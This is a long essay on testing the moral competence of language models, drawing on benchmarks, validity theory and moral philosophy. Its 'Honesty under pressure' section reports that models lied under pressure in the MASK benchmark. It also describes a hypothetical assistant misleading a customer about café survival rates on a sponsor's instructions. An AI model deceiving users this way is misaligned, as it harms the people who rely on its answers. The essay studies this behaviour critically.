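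Researchers have so far found it easier to test for stability. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case after changes that should not matter morally. Testers then don't have to judge whether each list of features is correct. To do that on a large scale, they would have to rely on another model, whose moral judgement they would have to test first. But a model that answered "harm, fairness and consent" to everything would pass a test of stability alone. Models' verdicts are not always stable either. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers could shift when "Case 1" and "Case 2" were relabelled "(A)" and "(B)".

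Whichever kind of change a tester uses, someone must first decide which changes are relevant. Permission to open the letters is clearly relevant. Whether the man is the flatmate's brother is less clearly so, and two testers who disagree about that will give the same model different scores. Testers can begin with changes that almost everyone classifies the same way, but the results will then be least informative about the cases on which people most want advice.

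### Recognising, understanding and acting on reasons

Lazar gives the fullest account of what such tests should look for. He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. A reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something. For example, the fact that a letter is private counts against opening it. Moral competence is the part of this ability that concerns moral reasons.

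He divides normative competence into an analytical part, knowing which reasons there are and which actions they support, and a practical part, being disposed to act accordingly. Either can exist without the other. A man may know that he ought to visit his mother and not go, and a woman who would do badly in a philosophy seminar may be reliably kind.

Lazar's lab has mostly studied analytical competence, and he describes this as a bet that it will help with practical competence. He concedes that people who want to become better don't usually start with a doctorate in moral philosophy. He is optimistic because AI systems will face far too many situations for anyone to write a rule for each, so something has to recognise the relevant reasons automatically. This is a good argument that analytical competence is necessary for good conduct, but it doesn't show how much analytical competence contributes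 to it.

To test analytical competence, Lazar distinguishes reasoning well about a single case (local competence) from judging many cases coherently (global competence). Local competence means noticing the relevant features, connecting them to reasons, and combining the reasons into an argument for a sensible conclusion. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to go through these steps. Lazar reports that judges who didn't know the source rated the models' analyses of a dozen cases at least as highly as the human ones, but that the models did worse when the cases contained a lot of irrelevant detail. A dozen cases are very few, and Lazar has come to distrust judges' preferences because length and style sway them, a problem that also affected the comparison of GPT-4 with students. He assesses competence by whether an answer is reasonable rather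 than whether it matches a list of right verdicts, an approach he also takes with Snoswell and Kilov in *Beyond Verdicts*.

Lazar divides global competence into consistency, robustness and coherence. A consistent model gives the same answer to the same question, and a robust one gives the same answer after an irrelevant change. A coherent model's answers to different questions fit together. Lazar thinks coherence matters most, because a model can easily make up a justification for either side of a single case, and because we have no idea what an incoherent model will do in a situation unlike those it was trained on.

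His lab found a way to test one aspect of coherence without deciding any hard moral question. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven statements, or rungs, that differ in one respect and clearly get better from bottom to top. In an invented example, the bottom rung might be a charity curing one child and the top rung the charity curing a thousand. The model chose between each rung and an unrelated statement, such as a town getting a new library. It made this choice 20 times, with the order of the two reversed in half of them, and the researchers recorded how often the rung won. If the model prefers more cures to fewer, the charity should never win less often as the number of children goes up. The researchers tested each ladder against 30 different unrelated statements.

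The models gave the expected answer about 97 per cent of the time when the researchers asked them directly about the order of the rungs. In the indirect test, the best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent. GLM 4.5 Base, which lacked the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, scored 10 per cent. So the models could rank two things when asked directly, but did not apply that ranking consistently when they compared each with something else.

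Lazar doesn't claim that these forced choices predict what a model would do in a real situation. They don't show whether its values are good either, because a model could be coherent and still always put obedience to rules above people's lives. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also proposes measuring structural conditions such as coherence, without a human baseline, before anyone decides which values a model should have. Failing such a test is strong evidence against competence, but passing is only modest evidence for it.

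Lazar and May both want better tests, but they disagree about what current models can do. May does not believe that they have moral competence, though he thinks future systems might. Lazar thinks they are much closer to some parts of it than most people believe, and that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". This claim covers only one part of analytical competence, so the two disagree less than it seems. Lazar also gives the best reason to be cautious about his claim, which is that someone who reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters, so a model that reads the summary has little left to notice.

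### Honesty under pressure

A tester can check one important part of honesty, a normative property, without first settling a moral dispute. Many truthfulness tests score answers to factual questions as right or wrong, so a model loses marks for ignorance as well as dishonesty. *The MASK Benchmark*, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, separates the two by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it appears to believe.

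Suppose a tester tries this on the café owner's assistant. In a neutral conversation, the tester asks whether most new cafés in the town close within three years, then rephrases the question. If the assistant says yes each time, the tester records that as its belief. In a separate conversation, the assistant has instructions from a firm that sells coffee machines and wants its customers to stay enthusiastic. A customer asks the same question, and the assistant replies that most new cafés survive. The tester scores this as a lie because it contradicts the recorded belief.

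A second assistant says in both conversations that most new cafés survive. If that is false, the tester marks it down for accuracy but not for honesty, because the assistant has said what it believes. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more honest, and that leading models of the time readily lied under pressure despite doing well on tests of truthfulness.

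The procedure works only if the model believes its neutral answer. A model that told the same lie in both conversations would be judged honest but mistaken. Asking several times guards against random answers but not against a consistent lie. Some philosophers would also object to attributing beliefs to a language model. A tester can reply that "belief" here means only what the model says when it has no motive to say otherwise. That definition makes the test easier to defend but weakens its connection to honesty in people.

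Lying, as most people understand it, also involves an intention to deceive, and neither conversation shows one. The assistant may have treated the firm's instructions as a role to play. This possibility makes little difference to a customer who loses his savings, but it matters to anyone who wants to know why the assistant said what it did.

Comparing statements with beliefs also misses much of what honesty requires. The assistant could truthfully tell the customer that the three cafés nearest the station are thriving and leave out the nine that closed, or it could change the subject. If the score counts only lies, a model that dodges every question gets a perfect score. A perfect score also doesn't show why a model never contradicts its neutral answers. To find out, the tester would have to vary the situation, for example by asking the assistant to write a dishonest salesman's lines in a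 play, where saying false things wrongs nobody.

### When a score counts as a measurement

*Language Model Moral Competence*, from Lazar's lab, notes that in a few years researchers have produced many tests of moral competence based on different ideas of what competence is, and so have reached different conclusions about what models can do. Bridgman would have said that these tests measure different things. We need an account of what makes a test valid to decide which of them, if any, measures moral competence. Freiesleben (2026) compares three such accounts from psychology in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

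In the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to things we can observe. The tester has to set out this network first and then check whether the scores behave as it predicts. For a test of honesty such as MASK, this means checking whether high scores go together with other signs of honesty, as with the hundred business plans (convergent evidence), and whether the scores are independent of unrelated traits, such as knowledge of geography (discriminant evidence). The finding that larger models were more accurate but no more honest is encouraging on this account because it suggests that the honesty score does not just measure general ability.

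Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed the inferential account, which treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. If the coffee-machine firm used a MASK score to decide whether to let an assistant talk to customers, it would need evidence that the pressure in the test resembles the pressure of its own sales instructions. It would also have to consider how a wrong inference would affect customers. A historian who wanted the same model to summarise letters would need different evidence.

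Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended a causal account of validity in 2004. On this account, a test is valid only if the property it measures exists and differences in that property cause the differences in scores. A test of honesty would therefore be valid only if something in the model is its honesty, and models score higher because they have more of it.

Freiesleben favours the nomological account. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess morality as an inner attribute. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks or concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. He objects that the inferential account offers little help in saying what the test is supposed to measure. But he regards the accounts as partly complementary, and expects the inferential one to matter more once people begin to draw legal or ethical consequences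 from scores.

Borsboom's main objection to the nomological account is that correlations, however large, are never enough. Freiesleben replies that a real cause would produce correlations, so their absence would at least be evidence against the test. He also admits that when the scores and the network disagree, the data do not show which is wrong. For reasoning, researchers can start from a well-supported theory of how human abilities are related. It is hard to name a theory of moral competence with comparable support, so two teams could easily start from different networks and, on this account, would then mean different things by "moral competence".

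The nomological account also seems to set too low a standard for tests of moral competence in particular. The "because" in the definition of moral competence is causal, and correlations between scores can't establish causation. A tester can check the causal claim with an ordinary experiment, without finding a separate moral mechanism inside the model. The tester who gave the man permission to open the letters did this by changing one consideration and observing the verdict. The result shows that the permission affected the verdict, but not how.

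Few existing tests would fully satisfy any of these accounts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmarks were drawn from more than 46,000 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts answered a standard list of questions about each benchmark. Only 53.4 per cent of the reviewed papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and the reviewers accepted as evidence even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27 per cent used at least some material chosen because it was easily available.

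Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. In the example of the letters, a model that gets 18 of 20 cases right could have a true success rate from about 70 to 97 per cent. Another model that got 16 right may be just as good, but without an estimate of uncertainty, readers may conclude that it is worse.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which may be influential. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but disagreements between reviewers can't explain such a large shortage of evidence.

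Most of the papers, 78.2 per cent, defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, especially often in benchmarks for alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Their example is "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues advise researchers whose definition is contested to state it anyway and to say what it excludes. Readers can then see what a team measured, though some will still think the definition leaves out part of what it means to do no harm.

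## The view that ethical terms cannot be reduced to observable criteria

A team that follows the advice of Bean and colleagues will write down what it means by "harmless" and what its definition leaves out. Some philosophers think any such definition will leave something out, because no set of observable criteria can capture an ethical term. If they are right, nobody can define honesty by a test in the way Bridgman defined length by measuring with a rod, although a test might still give evidence of honesty. Their oldest argument is about what ethical words mean.

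### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argues against attempts to define "good", such as a hedonist's claim that it means "pleasant". If the two words meant the same thing, asking whether a pleasant afternoon was good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor was married. But people who understand both words do ask such questions, and they sometimes answer no, for instance about an afternoon spent enjoying a rival's failure.

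Moore thought the same would happen with any other definition. He concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can analyse into parts, and that it is not one of the natural properties scientists study. The argument also works for other ethical words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* gives the example that one can ask whether an act that maximises pleasure is right.

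Suppose a developer defines an honest assistant as one that passes the hundred-plan test. An assistant that discourages everybody would pass, so one can still ask whether an assistant that passes is honest. The developer can also require it to approve sound plans and to get a perfect score on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. But an assistant could do all this without mentioning the nine cafés that closed, and a customer could still ask whether it is honest. The developer then requires it to mention everything relevant. This leaves less room for doubt, but "relevant" here means roughly what the customer ought to hear, so the definition now contains an ethical idea.

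Some uses of "good" are easier to define. The philosopher Peter Geach argued against Moore that the meaning of "good" depends on the noun it modifies. If a knife is sharp, keeps its edge and is safe to hold, there is little doubt that it is a good knife. Similarly, a bank may be able to list what makes a good assistant for reviewing business plans. Listing what makes a good person would be harder, since people have no agreed purpose.

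Moore's argument also seems to rule out some correct definitions, because a correct definition can be news to someone who already understands the word. Mathematicians spoke of continuous curves long before anyone defined continuity precisely, as the condition that one can keep the change in height as small as one likes by moving a small enough distance horizontally. A student can understand "continuous" and still sensibly ask whether a curve that meets this condition is continuous. The answer is yes, so the fact that the question makes sense does not show that the definition is wrong.

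Two words with different meanings may name the same property. People understood the word "water" for thousands of years, but it took experiments to discover that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Väyrynen notes in *Shapelessness in Context* that a hedonist could similarly say that goodness and pleasantness are one property, but that nobody can discover this by reflecting on the words.

This reply defeats the inference from meanings to properties, but it doesn't yet give testers a criterion they can use. Chemists could agree on which samples were water before they knew its composition, and then look for what explained its behaviour. People also agree about many cases of right and wrong, but a criterion would be most useful where they disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), nobody has come close to a widely accepted, fully reductive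 definition of "morally right".

As Väyrynen points out, Moore allowed that all good things, and only good things, might share some natural property. If everything good increased happiness and nothing else did, a tester could measure happiness and never get a verdict wrong, although "good" would still not mean "increases happiness". So even if Moore's argument succeeds, it does not rule out a perfectly reliable test. To do that, a critic has to show something about which cases an ethical word applies to, not just what the word means.

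### McDowell on what cruel acts have in common

John McDowell made an argument of this kind in 1981. It works best with words such as "cruel" and "honest", which philosophers call thick because they both describe and evaluate. People might call it cruel to mimic a boy's stammer, to give one twin a present in front of the other, or to say nothing to one's wife for a week. A nurse who sets a child's broken arm causes more pain than any of these, but she is not cruel. Someone with no idea why cruelty matters could memorise the list but would not know which other acts belong on it.

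McDowell starts from supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Most moral philosophers accept it. If one husband's week of silence is cruel and another's is not, something else must differ, such as their reasons for being silent. But this does not guarantee that all cruel acts have something in common that can be described without ethical terms. One may have to understand cruelty already to see why they belong together. Simon Blackburn named this idea shapelessness.

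McDowell argued against philosophers who think that calling an act cruel has two separable parts: noticing some neutral fact about the act and disapproving of that fact. If cruel acts share no neutral fact, nobody can separate the parts. A tester attempts a similar separation when she asks experts for the observable signs of cruelty and gives the list to a program that counts them.

The evidence for shapelessness is thin. According to Väyrynen, McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. The boldest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone openly defend is that ethical terms are shapeless for all we know, and he replies that they may equally well not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weaker thesis, that no neutral pattern is part of what an ethical word means, from a stronger one, that there is no such pattern at all. If only the weaker thesis is true, someone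 may yet discover a pattern, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. A critic of checklists needs the stronger thesis, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish it just by thinking about concepts.

Väyrynen's main objection is that shapelessness, if it exists, is not unique to ethics. Perhaps nothing groups all pains together except that they are pains. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers, which are physical objects, but physics has no category that includes the spike, hand-cranked and electric kinds and nothing else.

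A tester who finds no pattern when she describes things in one vocabulary can try another. Tin openers are easy to test because the useful vocabulary describes what they do, and she can try one on a tin. If McDowell is right, the useful vocabulary for cruelty includes the word "cruel", so the tester needs judges who understand cruelty. She can still get an observable result by recording their verdicts, counting them and checking whether they agree. But that result relies on ethical judgement, which she has not replaced with criteria that anyone could apply.

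McNaughton and Rawling think a further problem would remain even if someone found the pattern. Suppose every cruel act turned out to share some describable feature. They would say that the feature's presence gives us a reason not to act, and that this is a separate fact, which no description of the feature includes. A tester could accept this, because she wants to know which acts are cruel and could leave it to others to explain why cruelty matters.

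### Dancy on reasons that change sides

Holism about reasons, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, gives a different reason to distrust lists of criteria. On this view, a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who accepts shapelessness must also accept holism, but one can accept holism without taking a view on shapelessness.

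The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates the view with a non-moral example. If something looks red to you, that is usually a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life.

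Testers often score free-form answers with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Suppose a rubric gives two points for being considerate and takes off a hundred for helping a torturer. Wiping the sweat from a man's brow is usually considerate, but in one of the encyclopedia's examples the man is sweating because he is torturing somebody. A guard who hands the torturer his tools scores −100, and a guard who also wipes his brow scores −98. That seems wrong, because the torturer's comfort is no reason in favour of anything the guard does. A larger penalty would not help, since the second guard would still score two points higher.

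The seven-duty decision system that Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe has the same weakness, since keeping a promise always adds to an action's total. W. D. Ross, who proposed the duties, thought that a promise always gives us some reason to keep it. Dancy disagrees, because if I have promised not to keep my next three promises, it is hard to say what reason I have to keep the first.

Generalists, who think moral judgement depends on principles, reply by adding conditions. They say that a promise gives a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, the promise was made under threat, and so on. Particularists such as Dancy object that the absence of a threat is not itself a reason to keep a promise; it only allows the promise to be a reason. That seems right, but a tester needs only the correct verdict, and a complete list of conditions would produce it whatever role each condition plays.

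Even if holism is true, a list of criteria could work. There may be a rule, which someone could write down, that determines whether a fact counts for or against an act in each case. On one reading of Kant, for example, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the happiness is consistent with the moral law. Dancy has answered that if holism is true, any such rule would be a "cosmic accident". A tester would then have no reason to expect the rule to hold in cases she hadn't checked.

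Holism does rule out a list with fixed weights, and the alternatives can be very long. A rubric that scores 20 yes-or-no features separately needs 20 weights. If any feature can also change the importance of any other, the tester has to consider 190 pairs. If every combination may matter in its own way, there are 1,048,576 combinations, most of which she will never see. Dancy's examples do not show which of these is closest to the truth. But in each example, we can name the one or two facts that make the difference, which is mildly encouraging for anyone writing a rubric.

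Some features may always count in favour of an act, or always against it. Roger Crisp proposes that virtues such as honesty and generosity always count in favour, though the considerate guard seems to be a problem for his view. Rebecca Stangl thinks that only vices count the same way in every case. On her view, mercy can make an act worse when the act is also unjust, but cruelty always counts against an act. If she is right, a tester can count cruelty against a system without first considering the context. The tester would still have to recognise cruelty, which may require the kind of understanding McDowell described.

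### How anyone learns an ethical word

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply to the particularists with the example of someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. He then hears that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges the act right. When he learns that many more people died as a result, he judges it wrong again. Particularists can accept this example, since his verdict changes with the facts. But he could state each of those facts without using an ethical term.

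Their argument against shapelessness is about how people learn a word like "cruel". A child hears people call perhaps a few hundred acts cruel. She then applies the word to acts that nobody has discussed with her, and other people mostly agree. If cruel acts had nothing in common describable in neutral terms, the old cases would give her no guidance about new ones, and this agreement would be extraordinary luck. They conclude that cruel acts must share a pattern that can be described in neutral terms.

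Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that words apply to things because of how those things are, so all the acts that a word fits should be alike in some way. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against this argument. The point about learning is a bigger problem for particularists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the hardest to answer of the three objections it presents to the rationality of particularist thinking.

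McDowell's supporters can say that the child learns a pattern, but one she can see only as she comes to understand why cruelty matters. Dancy's supporters compare ethical words with "and". The word often joins two statements, but it doesn't in "two and two make four", and it has another use when a parent finds a child downstairs at night and says "And what do you think you are doing?" Children learn all these uses without finding anything the uses have in common. Similarly, someone who has learnt what cruelty is knows a range of ways it can matter and can recognise new ones.

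But the child has only the faces and movements she sees and the words she hears to go on when she judges whether something is cruel, and her finite brain somehow produces a verdict from them. There must be some route from describable facts to her use of the word "cruel". Language models make this easier to believe, because they learn from text alone and tend to give the same answers as people on dilemmas where most people agree. This supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith, although that text is already full of ethical words.

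A model's ability to apply ethical terms is less helpful to someone who wants a checklist, because it may depend on billions of numbers that nobody can turn into criteria. Native speakers can similarly hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Väyrynen notes that a pattern too complicated for us to put into words would still be a pattern, so complexity alone does not make ethical terms shapeless. For a tester, though, a pattern that nobody can state looks much the same as no pattern. A model that has learnt how people use "cruel" has presumably learnt their mistakes as well.

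### When measures of fairness conflict

A tester can use an indicator of an ethical property without claiming that it defines the property, just as a doctor can use temperature as a sign of illness without supposing that illness is a temperature. Fairness is a good example of what indicators can and cannot show, because researchers have specified indicators of it with unusual precision.

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a system made by the company Northpointe that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and called the system biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe replied that the high-risk label meant the same for everyone, because Black and white defendants who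 received it reoffended at about the same rate.

Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings go together. She used four quantities, which one can calculate separately for each group:

- the base rate *p*, the proportion of the group who reoffend
- the precision PPV, the proportion of people labelled high-risk who reoffend
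- the miss rate FNR, the proportion of reoffenders whom the system labels low-risk
- the false positive rate FPR, the proportion of people who do not reoffend whom the system labels high-risk

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the system correctly labels *pN*(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a precision of 0.8, for example, there is one wrong label for every four correct ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly labelled high-risk. Dividing by the number who do not reoffend, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate:

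FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, only the first factor can differ. That factor depends on the base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
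| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Others labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a person in group B who will not reoffend. In the Broward County data, the base rates of reoffending were closer, at 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, but still different enough to make some imbalance unavoidable.

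One could lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05 by labelling far fewer of its members high-risk. If precision stayed at 0.8, the system would wrongly label only 25 people, but it would catch just 100 of the 500 reoffenders. One could instead raise group B's rate to 0.20 by wrongly labelling another 120 of its members, which would cut precision there to 0.5 and help nobody in group A. Better predictions could reduce group A's false positive rate to 0.05 while keeping its miss rate at 0.2. A high-risk label would then be right 94 per cent of the time in group A and 80 per cent of the time in group B, so it would no longer mean the same thing in both.

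*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. It considers three conditions. Within each group, a score of 30 per cent should mean that 30 per cent of the people who get it reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of those who don't. All three can hold together only if the system predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate. Coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those situations. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates the risks in her head.

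Somebody therefore has to decide which condition should give way, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not mean to recommend an answer. People can reasonably disagree about this without making a mistake in arithmetic. A man in group A who would never have reoffended can object that he was four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as a man like him in group B. A judge can reply that if she corrects for this, the same label will stand for different risks in the two groups, and she will have to treat people with the same label differently.

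Using the total number of wrong labels to choose between the measures assumes that labelling a harmless person high-risk is exactly as bad as missing someone who will reoffend. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At 2.6, catching one more reoffender would justify two extra false alarms but not three, and at 15 it would justify fourteen. Whoever picks the figure is deciding how much freedom harmless people should lose to prevent a crime. Any other measure used to choose between the measures would need the same kind of defence.

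The right choice also seems to vary with what happens to people who get the label. If it brings a longer sentence, the harm comes from false positives. But some programmes use risk scores to decide whom to help, and then the people with the strongest complaint may be reoffenders whom the system labelled low-risk. In hiring or university admissions, where law or policy can call for equal proportions, it may matter a good deal that 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B get the label. Chouldechova finds equal proportions hard to justify as a standard for predicting crime. This is roughly what a holist would expect, because the same gap between two groups can be a serious objection to one use of a system and no objection to another.

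The figures also do not show whether the outcome is the right one to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending in this setting as future arrest. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, people who behave alike will be arrested at different rates, and a system can satisfy Northpointe's criterion while reproducing that difference in its predictions.

These results rule out defining fairness as meeting all the measures at once, except in unusual conditions. They don't prove that fairness has no definition, because someone can still define it as equal precision without contradiction. But anyone who prefers a single measure has to explain why the others don't matter. Chouldechova concludes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Yet it took statistical work like hers to show that the harmless people in one group were bearing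 more of the errors, and that no adjustment to the system would satisfy everybody.

### Whether building moral machines changes what "moral" means

In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, the philosopher Anthony Beavers uses the history of the word "thinking" as a warning. He fears that people will stop noticing what their measures of morality leave out. If passing the Moral Turing Test is enough to be moral, then conscience and intention, which we used to think morality required, become just one way of being moral among others. Morality becomes a decision procedure that engineers can implement, and a machine that calculates with moral rules counts as a moral agent in the same sense as a person who feels bound by them. Beavers calls this nihilism because he thinks it removes the inner constraints, such as a bad conscience, that used to hold people to morality.

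If this fear is correct, people should gradually find it harder to call a product unfair or dishonest once a measure is available and the product passes it. That did not happen with COMPAS. The system met Northpointe's criterion, and critics kept calling it unfair. The mathematical work clarified the dispute without equating fairness with its formulas. COMPAS is only one case, and it attracted far more attention than most systems will. But Beavers's own example also counts against him a little, since he still knows that a smart phone isn't wise.

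His worry is more convincing when applied to organisations. Suppose a bank's contract with a supplier defines a fair lending model as one whose precision differs by no more than two points between groups. An employee may be sure that a model is unfair although it meets this standard, perhaps because it turns down far too many reliable borrowers from one town. She still understands the word "fair", but she has no grounds under the contract for rejecting the model. Even without machines, a headmaster can face the same problem if his school judges teachers by exam results and he knows that a good teacher has had a weak class. The bank can avoid this problem by letting people challenge a model that has passed.

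That would not answer Beavers's other charge, that moral responsibility is reduced to causing the harm. The employee may be able to show which model turned a reliable borrower away and which line of the contract allowed it, but she would still not know whether anyone, or anything, deserved blame.

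## The view that ethical conduct depends on reasons, character and responsibility

Many philosophers think good behaviour is ethical only if the agent acts for the right reasons, has a settled good character, or can answer for what it does. A lending model, for example, might treat every borrower fairly because its developers feared a lawsuit, and few people would admire the model for it. If these philosophers are right, a tester who records only behaviour may miss what makes that behaviour ethical.

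### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, and so never overcharges inexperienced customers such as children. Kant supposes that the shopkeeper does this only because a reputation for fair prices is good for business. He concludes that the shopkeeper's honesty conforms with duty but has no moral worth, because the shopkeeper does not act from duty.

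The shopkeeper's motive affects what he would do in other circumstances, so his conduct can provide evidence of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that he would gain £1 by overcharging a child and lose £100 of business if anyone found out. If he cares only about profit, he will charge the fair price whenever he thinks the chance of discovery is above 1 in 100. A thousand fair sales on a busy street are therefore no evidence about his motive, because he would have made them whether he cared about fairness or only about profit. A fair sale to a child who can't count, in an empty shop on the day before he retires, would be much better evidence.

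Good conduct still wouldn't prove that a person acted from duty. He may be afraid of divine punishment, or he may enjoy thinking well of himself. Kant believed that experience can never make us certain that anyone has acted purely from duty. He included our own acts, since we like to flatter ourselves about our motives. So on Kant's view, a tester who can't prove that a machine acted from duty is no worse off than someone who wonders about a neighbour's motives.

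### Aristotle's three conditions

Aristotle draws a similar distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Just acts are the acts a just person would do, but doing them is not enough to make someone just. The person must also know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character. Aristotle compares this with grammar, where someone can produce a correct sentence by luck or because another person dictated it. He contrasts it with crafts, in which a product such as a pot can be good whatever the maker's state of mind.

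Knowledge is the easiest to test for. A tester can ask the shopkeeper why he ran after a customer with her change, and whether he would have done so if she had told him to keep it. To test for a firm character, the tester needs to observe him on many occasions, including when he is tempted, and over years if possible. This is difficult with an AI system because its developer may retrain it or change its instructions within months, making it unclear whose character the earlier results described.

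Choosing an act for its own sake is the hardest condition to check. The tester can remove each rival motive she thinks of, as the empty shop removes the fear of discovery, but she can't remove motives she hasn't thought of. Knowledge is the easiest condition to test, but Aristotle says it counts for little in having a virtue, while the other two conditions count for everything.

### Whether a machine knows what it is doing

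Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, discuss a cash machine that, like the shopkeeper, gives every customer the right amount. Some defenders of moral machines call it implicitly ethical because it behaves consistently with honesty, although it doesn't act from honesty. Sison and Redín think the distinction between acting consistently with honesty and acting from it makes sense only for a being that could do otherwise. A rich politician may give to the poor out of kindness or for a photograph, but a cash machine can only follow its program. They point out that nobody calls a kettle ethical for heating water, and they would call the cash machine reliable instead.

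Sison and Redín say the same about systems that represent ethical rules and apply them to new situations, because these too can't depart from their algorithms. That is less convincing. A nurse's brain presumably follows regularities too, and when we ask whether she acts for good reasons, we want to know whether those regularities make her respond to a patient's pain. An algorithm might or might not make a system respond to such things, so the fact that a system follows one doesn't show whether it acts for good reasons. Sison and Redín also objected that such systems worked in a single field, such as chess, whereas ethics covers the whole of life. Language models have weakened that objection, since the same model can discuss a chess opening, a funeral and a kidney transplant.

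Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), thought that computers failed Aristotle's condition of knowledge. He defined information as data with meaning, and argued that computers process only the data. In his example, he pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. To judge this, one needs to know whether a mad skater was about to hit her, whether she asked for the push, whether he wanted her to fall in front of a lorry, or whether a bird startled him. The situation contains endless facts, and no algorithm can settle in advance which of them matter. Stahl thought people can tell because they have grown up among other people and share a world with them. Following Wittgenstein, he held that a word's meaning lies in its use, so a computer would have to take part in that use to understand the word.

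Stahl expected computers to fail the Moral Turing Test for some time. Twenty years later, GPT-4 failed the original version but passed the comparative one. Models now analyse short written cases fairly well, but in the experiment by Kilov and colleagues they had trouble with irrelevant detail, which is close to the difficulty Stahl described.

He had limited his claim to the computers of his day. He wrote that showing no computer could ever be a moral agent would require proving that computers will never understand meaning, which he thought would be hard. He doubted that programmers could supply meaning from the top down, and expected that a machine would have to learn it, probably with a body and emotions. Language models do learn, though from text rather than from living alongside anyone. They can use the words properly, so people who still deny that they understand what they write need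 a different argument.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that it would be wrong to use weapons that choose their own targets, even if the weapons one day made moral decisions as good as those of human soldiers. Their objection, as *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* explains, is that a machine can't act for the right reasons when it decides who lives and dies, so no improvement in performance would answer it. To act for a reason, one has to take some fact as counting in favour of the act, and they don't believe a machine can have that attitude towards anything.

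They compare the weapon to a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's race. Even if he shoots only people the laws of war allow him to shoot, most of us would not want an army to send him. They accept that the objection has limits, since a weapon that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers might be the better choice overall.

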